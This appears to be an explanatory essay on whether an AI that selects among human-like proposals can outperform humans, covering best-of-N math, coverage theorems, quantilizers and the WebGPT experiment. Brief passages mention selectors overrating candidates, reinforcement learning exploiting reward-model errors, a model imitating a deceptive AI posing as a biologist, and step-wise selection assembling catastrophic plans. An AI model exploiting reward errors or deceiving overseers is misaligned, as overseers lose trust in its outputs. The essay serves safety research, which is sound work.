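# Can an AI that only selects among human-like proposals outperform humans?

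## The scheme and the question of its ceiling

In some proposals for keeping advanced AI systems safe, an AI system generates options that a human might have come up with, and an overseer picks the one to use. Suppose a hospital manager wants to shorten the wait in the emergency department. A language model drafts fifty plans of the kind a competent manager might ordinarily write, such as putting a senior nurse at the front door, running blood tests in the evening as well, or treating sprains in a separate room. The manager reads the drafts and puts one into practice. The appeal for safety is that a person might have written any of these plans, so they are unlikely to rely on a trick that no manager would think of or accept.

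How capable such a system can become is much less clear. Because each draft resembles human work, the result may stay near human level however carefully the manager chooses. But a system that reliably acted on the best of fifty ideas might do rather well, since few managers get to do that for every decision. The answer also matters for safety, because developers have little reason to adopt a cautious design that performs badly.

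### Imitation, sampling and selection

A language model is a program that assigns a probability to each possible next word of a text. Developers train it to imitate a very large body of human writing by adjusting its internal numbers until its predictions fit what people wrote. Researchers call a model with only this training a base model. *Imitation-based agent* (Yudkowsky, 2016) describes the purest form of imitation, an AI that outputs whatever behaviour comes closest to what a reference human would do.

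The program writes a draft by sampling, which means it repeatedly picks the next word at random according to its probabilities and adds it to the text, so a second run yields a different draft. The proposal distribution is the probability of each possible draft before any selection. A setting called temperature controls how varied the drafts are. At temperature T, the program raises each next-word probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to one. A temperature of 1 leaves the learned probabilities unchanged, a lower one favours the most likely words, and a higher one makes words that people would seldom use at that point more likely. Human-likeness is therefore a matter of degree. From here on, a human-like proposal means a candidate that a human could plausibly have produced, which in practice is a sample from a model trained to imitate people.

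Whatever then chooses among the candidates is called the selector. In the hospital it is a human overseer, who can read fifty plans in an afternoon but could never read fifty thousand. Developers often train a second model, called a reward model, on comparisons in which people marked the better of two answers, so that it predicts which answer people would prefer. For some tasks, a set of automatic tests or a vote among the candidates can replace the reward model. The standard procedure is called best-of-N. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) describes it as drawing N candidates independently from the model, scoring each with the reward model, and returning the one with the highest score.

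Unlike best-of-N, reinforcement learning changes the model. *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025) defines it as learning to achieve a goal by trial and error. To apply it to a language model, developers let the model generate answers, score them, and adjust the model so that highly scored answers become more likely. After enough rounds, the outputs may look little like anything a person would write, because the training rewards only results. Unconstrained optimization is the broader term for any training or search that doesn't require outputs to resemble human work.

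### Where the idea came from

In *Mimicry and meeting halfway*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2015) worked on a close relative of the scheme, starting from two designs. An approval-directed system takes the action its overseer would rate most highly, and a mimic does what the overseer would have done. Approval seemed to suit weak systems, which are unlikely to fool the person rating them, and mimicry seemed to suit strong ones, which can imitate a human well. But real systems have uneven abilities, and a system might be able to manipulate its user before it can imitate them. Christiano therefore tried to combine the two designs.

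The proposal is a game with three players. A human performs a task, always successfully, while trying to make the work look like the AI's. The AI tries to pass for the human, and a second AI, the evaluator, tries to tell them apart. If the game settles with the evaluator unable to do so, the AI has learned to do the task by a method that both it and the human can carry out. Only the human, in deciding how to do the task, optimizes for success at it, and Christiano took this as a reason to think a carefully engineered catastrophe much less likely.

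Christiano describes the scheme's abilities as the "intersection" of the human's and the AI's, and warns that the intersection can be weaker than either. For example, if the human can move only by walking and the AI only by crawling, the pair cannot move at all. More exactly, the intersection can achieve a task if the evaluator cannot divide the ways of achieving it into two groups, one with no method the human can learn and the other with no method the AI can learn. Christiano expected that reaching the AI's full abilities would require bootstrapping, in which the products of one round help to build a stronger next round. FunSearch, AlphaEvolve and repeated rounds of selection are later versions of this idea.

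In this game, Christiano's AI has to be indistinguishable from the human in its whole pattern of behaviour, so it cannot be noticeably better. Christiano makes the same point in *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry* about an older imitation method, which will never outperform the expert it copies and will also reproduce the expert's measurable quirks. Best-of-N only requires each proposal to look human on its own. Anyone shown one of the hospital plans would believe a manager wrote it, but someone shown a hundred, each the best of fifty, might well notice that no manager is that consistent. Whatever advantage the scheme has over plain mimicry comes from the fact that selection can raise the average without producing any proposal outside the human range.

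### Three meanings of "better than human"

The claim that a system outperforms humans can mean different things, and evidence for one meaning is often weak evidence for another. Suppose the hospital model learned from plans written by two hundred managers.

- *Better than the average person imitated.* The chosen plan beats what a typical one of the two hundred would have written. This is the easiest bar to clear, since a single unselected draft already tends to sit near it.
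- *Better than the best person imitated.* The chosen plan beats what the ablest of the two hundred would have written. The system now has to do consistently what one of its sources did, or put together strengths that no single manager had.
- *Better than any human.* Nobody, inside the two hundred or out, would have produced a plan as good. Here it no longer helps that the training data happened to leave out the world's best hospital planner.

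All of these comparisons are also somewhat unfair, because the system gets fifty attempts and a selector, while the manager usually gets one attempt. A manager with a free month could also write fifty plans and pick the best, so the machine's win may partly reflect how easily it can produce drafts. The win is still real, but any account of it should include the number of attempts and the resources each one took.

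### Reach, cost and recognition

A generate-and-select system can fail to return a good answer for three reasons, and the remedies differ.

The reach limit applies when the good answer never appears among the proposals. If the best way to run the emergency department depends on a mathematical method that nobody has invented, it will not appear in fifty drafts or in fifty million. Silver and Sutton give the example of an AI trained on human reasoning from 300 years ago, which might have approached a physical problem in terms of Newtonian mechanics. On their account, moving past that took hypotheses, experiments and observed results. Sampling more answers from an AI trained on old books would not supply these.

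The cost limit applies when the good answer can appear, but so rarely that finding it costs too much. If one draft in a million contains the plan that would halve the wait, finding it means paying for about a million drafts and a way to screen them.

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, give this a precise form. Coverage, loosely, is how much probability the proposal distribution gives to good answers. Take a reference source that produces good answers, and let q(y) be the probability that it gives answer y and p(y) the probability that the model does. Their coverage profile is

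Cov_N = Pr[ q(y) / p(y) ≥ N ], with y drawn from the reference source.

In words, it is the share of the reference source's answers that the model gives at least N times less often than the source does. Chen and colleagues prove that best-of-N with roughly N samples, and a selector that can identify correct answers, falls short of the reference source by about this amount. If the source always gives one particular correct answer and the model gives it once in a thousand tries, a hundred samples will find it about 10% of the time and three thousand about 95% of the time. They also show that training on next-word prediction tends to carry the training text's coverage over to the model, but they see little hope of good coverage on a task that the text covers badly.

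In principle, a language model gives every string of words at least a tiny probability, so it could propose any answer eventually, and hopeless cases are just those that would take an absurdly large number of samples. In practice, many systems sample only from the most likely next words that together make up, say, 95% of the probability, so they can never produce an answer that needs a word outside that set.

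The recognition limit applies when a good answer is among the proposals but the selector passes it over. The manager may discard the best plan because it looks dull, or because its benefit depends on a fact about patient flow that the manager does not know. *Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry* (Yue and Qu, 2026) measured how large this loss can be. A small language model attempted 441 hard geometry problems sixteen times each. On average, a single attempt was right 24.2% of the time, but at least one of the sixteen attempts reached the right number on 68.9% of the problems (a measure called pass@16). The selector, a vote weighted by a trained checker's confidence in each attempt, chose the right answer on 38.0%. The system therefore lost about 31% of the problems to failures of recognition and never produced a right answer for the remaining 31%. Sixteen attempts are too few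 to tell whether those remaining problems were beyond the model or only needed more attempts. The selector did worst on problems where the right answer appeared only once or twice in the sixteen attempts, which is where better selection would add most.

Even the 68.9% somewhat overstates the model's ability. In a separate check, Yue and Qu took 195 problems for which a right answer had turned up and asked a stronger model whether the reasoning behind one right answer to each followed from the problem statement. It accepted the reasoning in 12 of the 195 cases. An overseer who wants a sound argument as well as the right number has far less to choose from.

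*Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (2025) calls the difference between pass@k and the selector's success rate by its usual name, the generation-verification gap, and notes that the success rate can never exceed pass@k. A mediocre selector loses less when its scores track true quality more closely. In simulations from *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026), a selector whose scores had a correlation of 0.5 with true quality captured half the gain of a perfect selector when choosing among 4,096 candidates.

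Poor coverage and poor recognition also make each other worse. Huang and colleagues prove that no selection method, however much computation it uses, can guarantee a shortfall below ¼√(C·ε²), where ε² is the reward model's average squared error on the proposing model's outputs and C grows as good answers become rarer in the proposal distribution. A larger N doesn't always help either. As the number of candidates becomes very large, the reward model is increasingly likely to have overrated the top-scoring one. On a set of school mathematics problems, Huang and colleagues saw best-of-N accuracy rise with N and then fall.

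### The argument against the scheme

The case that human-like selection is a dead end runs in three steps:

1. Selection among human-like proposals has a ceiling.
2. The ceiling makes such systems uncompetitive.
3. Developers therefore turn to unconstrained optimization.

Silver and Sutton give two reasons to expect a ceiling. Their objection about reach is that imitating humans "likely cannot achieve superhuman intelligence" across many important topics, because new theorems and technologies lie outside existing human data. Their objection about recognition is that relying on an expert to pick the best of several actions before seeing the consequences usually imposes an "impenetrable ceiling", since the system cannot discover strategies that the expert underrates. A hospital could answer the second objection by testing each shortlisted plan on a different ward instead of relying on the manager's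 hunch, but the first would remain if the drafts were still human-like.

Every method has a ceiling, so the argument also depends on this one being low enough to make a practical difference. A system whose limit was well above the level of the best human planner would still be worth buying.

In this debate, a safer design is competitive if it performs well enough, at an acceptable cost, for developers to choose it over the alternatives. *"Act-based approval-directed agents", for IDA skeptics* (2026) raises the worry that systems may fall short of this if they evaluate their own plans with a learned copy of a human supervisor's judgement. Suppose such a system is meant to invent advanced nanotechnology and hits on an idea in terms that no living person understands. The learned copy could not interpret the idea, so it could not tell whether the plan was good. The example is strong for frontier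 science but much weaker for the emergency department, where a competent manager can follow every proposed plan. Most paid work is probably more like the emergency department, though the work that decides a race between AI laboratories may not be.

Silver and Sutton openly recommend the last step. They want systems to learn from signals in the world, such as exam results, error rates or a patient's resting heart rate, instead of from a human's advance opinion, though users could still steer which signals count. A ceiling is only one possible motive for developers to make this move ("Would a ceiling push developers toward unconstrained optimization?" covers the evidence on whether it has been theirs). Christiano thought the main trouble with mimicry was that imitating a person is often harder than reaching the goal some other way. Christiano's post *Against mimicry* describes a person who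 stacks blocks in three seconds and succeeds 95% of the time, and a robot that needs ten seconds to stack them. By many natural measures of similarity, the robot imitates the person best by knocking the blocks over every time, because only its failures can look just like the person's. Christiano concluded that falling back on maximization is a sensible response, and this reasoning does not depend on a ceiling on human-like performance.

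### The case for ordinary ideas

However, much of what experts do is choose well among ordinary ideas. A medical student and a senior physician may list the same five possible diagnoses for a patient, but the physician ranks them better. If this is typical, human-like proposals already contain most of what good performance requires, and a better selector would improve results by choosing better among them.

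The effect grows when a task consists of many decisions. Suppose a plan involves twenty independent choices, and a competent person gets each one right 80% of the time. A single draft gets all twenty right about 1% of the time. If the model instead proposes three options for every choice, and the overseer always spots a right one when it is there, each choice comes out right 99.2% of the time and the whole plan about 85% of the time. Hardly any manager would have produced the complete plan, even though an ordinary manager would have written each part of it. This result depends heavily on the assumption that the overseer never errs, and real choices are seldom independent.

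Programming offers some support. In *Fewer Bits, More Tries*, Galanti, Susskind and Malach (2026) gave a language model with 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) eight attempts at each task and picked one using the tests visible to the system. They compared it with a single attempt by a 32-billion-parameter model from the same family. The small model scored 89.4% against 85.1% on one set of tasks and 62.7% against 56.6% on another, was slightly ahead on a third and was level on the fourth. A still smaller model, with 3 billion parameters, stayed behind the large one on two of the four sets even with eight attempts. Selection therefore made up for a good deal of missing ability, but only up to a point. The experiment compares models with each other, not with people, and the selector had the great advantage of being able to run the code, which a hospital manager cannot do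 with a proposal.

A quantilizer picks at random from the top fraction of a trusted set of actions, such as the best 1% of what a model of humans would do. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* compares the result to getting a biologist on the best day of their life. The paper also notes that as the fraction shrinks, the samples come from further out in the distribution, where the model may be imitating someone far more capable than the people its users had in mind, or something other than a human, such as a deceptive AI posing as a good biologist. A developer who raises N to get past the cost limit is sampling from that same region, where it is less reassuring that a model of humans produced the proposal.

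## How much choosing the best of many samples can add

Take a problem whose answers are simply right or wrong, with a selector that recognizes a right answer whenever one turns up. The model answers correctly with probability p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p, so k attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The system succeeds in every other case, which gives

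pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

If a model has probability p = 0.1 of solving a problem on each independent attempt, the chance that at least one attempt succeeds is 65% with ten attempts and 99% with 44. If p = 0.001, the chance is only 1% with ten attempts and 63% with a thousand, and reaching 99% takes about 4,600. The first success takes 1/p attempts on average, so when p is ten times smaller, solving the problem takes about ten times as many attempts. If p = 0, no number of attempts will produce a success.

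In practice nobody knows the true p, and using the measured share of right answers instead gives estimates that are too low on average, as *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) explains. If the true p is 0.1 and a researcher makes ten attempts, all ten fail about a third of the time, and the estimate of pass@10 is then zero. On average the estimate is 49%, while the true figure is 65%. The paper's remedy is to generate a larger pool of answers, count the right ones, and calculate the chance that at least one of k answers drawn from the pool without replacement is right.

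A test set also mixes easy and hard problems, which changes the shape of the curve. If half the problems have p = 0.1 and half have p = 0.001, average success is 5% with one attempt, 33% with ten, 55% with a hundred and 82% with a thousand. Each tenfold increase in attempts adds a similar amount, much like the curves DeepMind measured for its programming system AlphaCode. On any single problem, though, the failure rate falls exponentially. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) attributes the slow average improvement to the problems with very low p, a few of which are still being solved for the first time long after the easy ones have been solved.

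### Possible in principle, too rare in practice

Unless the developer cuts off unlikely words, a language model can in principle write any text, so p is never exactly 0. This is because the model computes each next word's probability by raising the number e to a score, which always gives a positive result. Wahi (2026) notes in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* that a behaviour can still be too unlikely to appear in any practical number of samples.

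If the model gives each word of a particular 200-word plan a probability of one half, the whole text has a probability of about 6 × 10⁻⁶¹. A machine that had drawn a billion plans every second since the Big Bang would have drawn about 4 × 10²⁶, far too few to have a realistic chance of including that one.

The hospital manager can use any draft that proposes putting a senior nurse at the front door. Thousands of different wordings do this, and their probabilities add up, so the idea might appear in one draft out of twenty. An idea that depends on undiscovered mathematics has no such stock of familiar wordings, so the number of drafts needed to find it can rule it out as firmly as if the model were unable to produce it.

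### The best of N drafts and the best of N people

Most plans are better or worse rather than right or wrong. If the quality of the drafts follows a normal distribution (the bell curve), the best of N drafts lies on average

N ∫ x φ(x) Φ(x)^(N−1) dx

standard deviations above the mean. Here φ(x) is the height of the bell curve at x and Φ(x) is the share of drafts below x. The integral adds up the cases in which one of the N drafts lands at x and the other N − 1 all fall below it.

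Cook (2026), in *Calculating the expected range of normal samples*, tabulates the average distance between the highest and lowest draws from a normal distribution. Half that distance is the expected gain from choosing the best draft, which is 1.5 standard deviations for ten drafts and 2.5 for a hundred. For larger numbers, Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues (2024), in *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function*, approximate the gain as (0.2069 ln ln N + 0.942)⁴, where N is the number of drafts and ln is the natural logarithm. This gives 3.2 standard deviations for a thousand drafts and 4.9 for a million.

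Suppose an average draft would cut the emergency department's wait by 20 minutes, with a standard deviation of 5. The best of ten drafts would then cut it by about 28 minutes, the best of a hundred by 33, the best of a thousand by 36 and the best of a million by 44. Going from one draft to ten adds nearly 8 minutes, while going from ten to a million adds less than 17 more.

These figures depend heavily on the assumption that quality follows a bell curve. If quality is instead spread evenly between a worst and a best possible plan, choosing the best of even unlimited drafts gains only 1.7 standard deviations. If it follows an exponential distribution, where outstanding plans are still rare but much more common than under a bell curve, choosing the best of a million drafts gains about 13. Selection should therefore help most in fields where a few ideas are worth far more than the rest, if the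 model produces such ideas.

A gain of several standard deviations isn't necessarily superhuman, because people vary too. Suppose the hospital model imitates its two hundred managers perfectly, so that each draft is like picking a manager at random and asking for one plan. The best of two hundred drafts is then roughly as good as the plan from the best of two hundred managers. More exactly, the best of N drafts beats the best of M people's plans with probability N/(N + M), because each of the N + M plans is equally likely to be the best. The best of a thousand drafts would beat all two hundred managers' plans 83% of the time, but only 50% of the time if each manager wrote five plans. If everyone alive wrote one plan, the best of a million drafts would beat them all only about once in 8,000 trials. So drawing on many people's answers doesn't by itself take a system past the best human, and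 it takes the system past a particular group only if the system makes more attempts than the group did.

Changing the request can do more than adding samples. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* suggests asking the model for the plan of a good and "extremely capable" person. If that raised the average draft by two standard deviations without narrowing the spread, the best of ten drafts would be as good as the best of nearly 3,000 from the original request. The post warns that the same request raises the odds of harm, since the model might play a brilliant biologist whose useful invention also makes engineered pandemics easier. The method also requires the model to have learned from its training text what extremely capable people write.

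### How far selection moves the model

The KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far selection moves a system from the model's ordinary behaviour. If p(y) is the probability that the model produces answer y and s(y) is the probability that the system returns y after selection, then

KL = Σ s(y) log( s(y) / p(y) ).

Selection multiplies the probability of each answer by some factor, and the KL divergence is the average logarithm of that factor over the answers the system returns. It is zero if selection changes nothing and infinite if the system can return an answer the model could never produce, which is impossible with best-of-N. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits.

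For best-of-N the calculation is short. Give each draft a rank u between 0 and 1, equal to the share of possible drafts that it beats. An ordinary draft is equally likely to have any rank, while the rank of the best of N has density N·u^(N−1). The average logarithm of that density is log N + (N − 1) × (average of log u), and the average of log u for the winning draft is −1/N. This gives

KL = log N − (N − 1)/N.

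For N = 64, that is 4.16 − 0.98 = 3.17 nats, or about 4.6 bits.

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that this formula, which many researchers had treated as exact, is only an upper bound. In their simplest example, the model has two equally likely answers, one better than the other. Choosing the better one every time moves the system by only log 2, or 0.69 nats, however large N is, while the formula grows without limit. The formula is nearly exact when the model almost never produces the same answer twice, as with long plans.

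Beirami and colleagues also show that the best of N drafts beats a fresh, unselected draft at most N/(N + 1) of the time. The table lists this win rate with the other two measures.

| Drafts (N) | Expected gain, bell curve (standard deviations) | Highest possible win rate | KL bound (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 | 90.9% | 1.40 |
| 64 | 2.3 | 98.5% | 3.17 |
| 100 | 2.5 | 99.0% | 3.62 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 99.9% | 5.91 |
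| 1,000,000 | 4.9 | 99.9999% | 12.82 |

Best-of-N comes close to the largest gain possible for the distance it moves the system. When quality follows a bell curve, a method that moves the system by D nats can raise average quality by at most √(2D) standard deviations. Best-of-64 moves it by 3.17 nats, so the limit is 2.5 standard deviations, and the actual gain is 2.3.

Another limit may matter more for safety. Best-of-N can make any single answer at most N times as likely, because an answer has to appear among the N drafts to be chosen. If the model writes a catastrophic plan once in a billion drafts, best-of-64 returns one at most 64 times in a billion, even if the selector always picks a catastrophic plan when one appears. The guarantee weakens in proportion to both N and the model's own rate of catastrophic plans.

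### Jermyn's cost argument

Adam Jermyn argued in *Quantilizers and Generative Models* (2022) that this kind of selection yields too little optimization for the number of samples it needs. Keeping only the top fraction q of a model's outputs provides log₂(1/q) bits of optimization, but finding one such output takes about 1/q samples. Six bits therefore require about 64 samples, twelve bits 4,096 and eighteen bits 262,144. Jermyn judged this "likely uncompetitive on capabilities relative to just using bigger models trained for longer".

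Beirami and colleagues analyse a system that keeps drawing drafts until one clears a fixed bar. If each draft has probability q of clearing it, the system needs 1/q draws on average, and its KL divergence from the model is exactly log(1/q). With an average of 64 draws, its win rate is 99.2%, slightly above the 98.5% for best-of-64, but it also moves further from the model. In *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, Sriraman and Block (2026) consider a target source that gives some answers up to M times as often as the model does. They prove that in some cases any method that samples and scores whole answers needs roughly M samples to come close to the target, even with a perfect selector.

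Whether more samples are worth paying for depends on how valuable the added bits are. On the problem with p = 0.1, 44 samples raise the success rate from 10% to 99%, a large practical gain from under six bits. If a draft costs ten cents, a thousand drafts cost $100, which is very little for redesigning an emergency department. A million drafts cost $100,000 and add only another 1.6 standard deviations. The overseer's time is the tighter constraint, since reading even a thousand plans at five minutes each takes over 80 hours.

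Some evidence supports Jermyn's comparison with bigger models. In the programming experiment by Galanti and colleagues, eight attempts by a model with 7 billion parameters often beat one attempt by a model with 32 billion. But the computation needed to generate text grows roughly in proportion to the number of parameters, so if the answers were equally long, the eight attempts took about 75% more computation than the single one. Selection avoided the need to train the larger model, but a developer with many answers to produce would probably still prefer the larger model.

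Yet a bigger model trained for longer on human writing still imitates humans. A developer who follows Jermyn's advice keeps the proposals human-like and can also select among them, with the first few samples again adding the most per unit of compute. The argument is therefore a reason to avoid very large N, but a much weaker reason to avoid human-like proposals.

A reply to Jermyn's post suggests training a student model on the selected outputs. The developer then runs the selection once, and later answers need only one sample each. The training changes the proposal distribution, and repeated rounds can move it far from the original human writing.

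### When the model's coverage is good enough

Chen and colleagues prove two theorems about their coverage profile and best-of-N. The first shows when good coverage is enough for best-of-N to score nearly as well as a reference source. Cov_M is the share of the source's answers that the model gives at least M times less often than the source does. If Cov_M is at most one half and N is at least 2M·log(1/δ), then best-of-N with a perfect selector falls short of the source's average score by at most Cov_M + δ, on a scale from 0 to 1.

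Suppose the source is an expert hospital planner, and 5% of the planner's answers are ones the model gives at most 1/100 as often as the planner does. With δ set to 1%, about 920 samples are enough to come within six percentage points of the planner.

The companion theorem shows that coverage is also necessary. For any model, any source and any N of at least 2, there is some right-or-wrong task on which best-of-N falls short of the source by at least half of Cov_2N. For example, if the model gives a fifth of the planner's answers 2,000 times less often than the planner does, then on some task the best of a thousand samples scores at least ten points below the planner. This is a worst case, because the proof builds the task by counting only the answers the model neglects as right. On a real task, those answers may be no better than the ones the model gives often.

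Neither theorem limits selection to human-level performance. If the reference source were a superhuman planner, selection would still match it as long as the model produced the planner's answers often enough, which again depends on what the training text covers.

A low average prediction error doesn't guarantee good coverage with a practical number of samples. Using only the KL divergence between the training text and the model, Chen and colleagues estimate that roughly e^(KL/δ) samples are enough, where δ is the tolerated shortfall. For a divergence of 2 nats and a shortfall of 0.1, that is about 485 million samples, and the divergence usually grows with the length of the answer. But the estimate can be far too pessimistic. When they lengthened the paths in a graph path-finding experiment from 8 to 24 intermediate layers, the divergence grew in proportion, but coverage at the end of training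 hardly changed. They had designed the task to show this by including a small share of problems that the model could not learn and that drove up the divergence, so the experiment doesn't show how often the estimate is too pessimistic.

For an imperfect selector, Huang and colleagues bound the shortfall by two terms. The first, for missing good drafts, shrinks roughly as C/N, and the second, for overrating drafts, grows as √(N·ε²). Sriraman and Block reply that average reward is often the wrong measure, since reward models learn from comparisons between answers. Measured by win rate, best-of-N with a well-chosen N is as good as any method that samples and scores whole answers, up to a logarithmic factor. They also prove that performance doesn't decline at large N if the system returns a random answer from the top N/M instead of the top-scoring one, for example one of the best hundred out of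 ten thousand. This is in effect a quantilizer.

### Selecting steps instead of whole plans

A selector can need far fewer samples if it checks each step instead of only finished answers. Suppose a plan has 20 steps, and the model gets each one right half the time. A complete draft is right about once in 1,050,000 attempts (2²⁰), so finding a correct plan by sampling whole drafts takes about 21 million proposed steps on average. If a reliable selector checks each step before the model goes on, the model needs an average of two proposals per step, or 40 in all. In *On the Query Complexity of Verifier-Assisted Language Generation*, Botta, Li and colleagues (2025) prove more generally that a text of D binary choices takes D·2^D calls to the model without step checks and 2D with them.

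This saving depends on a judge that, in Botta and colleagues' definition, accepts a partial plan exactly when some way of completing it successfully still exists. That is much harder than judging whether the latest step looks sensible. Moving the senior nurse to the front door may be an excellent step unless step 14 will need the same nurse in the treatment area. For some problems, judging a partial plan this way is as hard as solving the whole problem. In one of Botta and colleagues' examples, the task is to choose a set of weights that add up to an exact total. Checking a finished set is easy, but deciding whether the first few choices can still lead to the total is, in general, computationally intractable.

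A fallible judge can still greatly reduce the number of proposed steps needed if someone checks the finished plan. If the judge accepts every right step and 5% of the wrong ones, about 38% of the resulting 20-step plans are right throughout, and finding one takes roughly 100 proposed steps. If the judge accepts 20% of the wrong steps, finding one takes about 1,300, still far below 21 million. For plans of a thousand steps, though, even those accepted by the better judge would almost never be fully correct.

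Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers*, show that subtler errors accumulate too. Their ideal judge scores a partial answer by the average result when the model finishes it. This average is usually intractable to compute, so developers train a model to estimate it. In one of their examples, the estimate is accurate but arrives one step late, so it doesn't help choose the current step, and the system does no better than the unaided model. The late estimate does show whether the previous step was a mistake, and they prove that a method that sometimes goes back and erases steps can keep many such errors from growing with the length of the answer.

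Voting can replace a judge when the model usually gets each step right. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a system that keeps sampling a step until one option leads by k votes. The paper's calculations assume that each step has only one wrong option. If each sample is right 90% of the time, requiring a lead of nine votes gives a million-step run a more than 99% chance of having no errors, and takes about eleven samples per step. The method needs the right option to be the most common one. In the 20-step example, where right and wrong steps are equally common, a vote would be no better than tossing a coin.

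Ordinary language tasks rarely divide so neatly, and choosing block by block saves fewer samples on them. Beirami and colleagues report that it generally reaches a similar balance between reward and KL divergence with about a tenth of the samples.

Another objection to selecting step by step is about safety, because a plan made of ordinary steps may be unusual as a whole. In the 20-step example, the model proposes each chosen step half the time, but it would write the whole plan only once in a million drafts. Selecting by steps finds that plan with far fewer samples, but the plan is just as unusual. Best-of-1,000 on whole plans can raise the probability of a disastrous plan by a factor of at most 1,000, while best-of-3 at each of 20 steps can raise it by a factor of up to 3²⁰, or about 3.5 billion. The computation needed to sample whole plans therefore also limited how unusual the result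 could be.

In the hospital, each of twenty steps might trim a little spare capacity, as managers do every week. Together, the steps could leave the department with no reserve for a bad night, even though the overseer approved each one. The same freedom to combine ordinary steps into an exceptional plan could also let the system outperform the best human planner, so a developer cannot simply remove it. Checking the complete plan would catch some dangerous combinations, as long as the overseer can judge a plan that no manager would have written.

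## WebGPT and the choice among imitated human answers

The closest experiment to the hospital scheme is WebGPT, a question-answering system that OpenAI built in 2021. A language model learned to imitate people looking up answers with a web browser, and a second model, which predicted human preferences, chose among its answers. *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) credits Christiano and Beth Barnes with suggesting the project. The language model was GPT-3, which is far behind today's systems, but the experiment is still useful because it tried imitation, selection and reinforcement learning on one task and compared the results with the people the model had imitated.

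### How the system worked

Most of the questions came from "Explain Like I'm Five", a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations of things like why society treats certain words as bad. OpenAI built a text-only browser in which a person or a model could search, follow links, scroll and quote passages. After collecting quotes, the person or model wrote a paragraph citing them.

Contractors, most of whom had a university degree, recorded about 6,000 demonstrations, each taking roughly 15 minutes. The researchers then trained GPT-3 to predict each command and word the contractors produced, a method called behaviour cloning. The resulting model supplied the human-like proposals.

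The selector is a reward model trained on about 16,000 human comparisons between model-written answers. Contractors made about 21,500 comparisons in total, spending roughly ten minutes on each. They judged whether each claim was common knowledge or backed by a reliable quoted source, but didn't research the facts themselves. As with chess ratings, the gap between two scores gives a predicted chance of winning. If one answer scores s points more than another, the predicted chance that a person prefers it is 1/(1 + e^(−s)), or 73% for a lead of one point.

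For each new question, the imitator made 64 attempts, each with its own searches and up to 100 browsing actions. The reward model then picked the answer it scored highest, without any human reading the 64 candidates.

The method came from an earlier OpenAI project on summarizing Reddit posts. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained a reward model on human comparisons and used it mainly for reinforcement learning. In 61% of comparisons, judges preferred the summaries from the resulting 1.3-billion-parameter model to those the posts' authors had written. For a model ten times larger that was trained only to imitate the authors' summaries, the figure was 43%. The preference-trained models wrote longer summaries, but this explains only about five percentage points of their lead over the authors.

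### What selection added

Judges preferred WebGPT's selected answers to the demonstrators' own 56% of the time, and to the highest-voted Reddit answers 69% of the time. An earlier system's answers had beaten the Reddit answers 23% of the time. The best of 64 answers beat a single answer from the plain imitator 68% of the time, compared with only 58% for the version trained by reinforcement learning.

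The rating scale allows a rough estimate of how the imitator compared with the people it copied. Winning 68% of comparisons corresponds to a lead of 0.75 points, and winning 56% to a lead of 0.24. If the scale is consistent, the imitator was about half a point behind the demonstrators and would have beaten them around 37% of the time. By the same calculation, reinforcement learning would have raised that to about 45%, still less than half.

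Nakano and colleagues found that doubling the number of demonstrations raised the imitator's score by about 0.13 points. If that trend continued, matching the best of 64 through imitation alone would take more than fifty times as many demonstrations, or over 80,000 hours of contractors' time.

Selection could beat the demonstrators because it used information that their demonstrations lacked. Behaviour cloning imitates careless and excellent demonstrations alike, while the comparisons record which answers people prefer. The system also had far more attempts. A demonstrator working at the usual pace would need 16 hours to write 64 answers to one question, and some of those would surely use a better source or explain the point more clearly than the first.

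Nakano and colleagues also say that imitation alone might beat the demonstrators by producing "a less noisy policy", though they wouldn't expect it to. Contractors make different mistakes, such as misreading a page or writing a muddled sentence, but they share good habits. A model that reproduces their typical behaviour would therefore leave out many of the mistakes, much as a vote does (see "Pooling the judgement of chess players and forecasters").

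This effect was probably too weak to explain WebGPT's result. Stiennon and colleagues sampled their summaries at temperature zero, which removes sampling randomness, and the imitator still lost to the human authors. The 37% estimate for WebGPT's imitator also suggests that the effect was too weak.

The 68% is also well short of the 98.5% that best-of-64 could reach with a perfect selector and perfectly consistent judges. Some of the gap comes from inconsistent judging, since two contractors comparing the same pair of answers agreed only 73% of the time. The reward model's mistakes presumably account for much of the rest.

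### Selection and reinforcement learning on the same reward model

WebGPT's selection and reinforcement learning both optimized against the same kind of reward model, so the difference between 68% and 58% needs explaining. Nakano and colleagues suggest four reasons:

- Selection spends more computation on each question.
- The web is unpredictable. With 64 attempts the system can visit many more sites and judge what it found afterwards, whereas the reinforcement-learned model has to commit to one search.
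- Most of the reward model's training data came from the imitator and from selection, so its scores may be less reliable on the output of reinforcement learning.
- Reinforcement learning needs careful tuning, and selection doesn't.

Combining reinforcement learning with selection gave little benefit over selection alone. Both methods exploit the same errors in the reward model, and reinforcement learning makes the model's answers less varied, which leaves the selector less to choose from. Tuning the baseline imitator's training time and temperature closed much of the gap that the researchers had first seen between it and the model trained with reinforcement learning.

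DeepMind developed a similar system, GopherCite, at about the same time. It drew several answers from search results and ranked them with a reward model. *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022) reports agreement with WebGPT's findings on how reinforcement learning compares with supervised training when a reward model reranks the answers.

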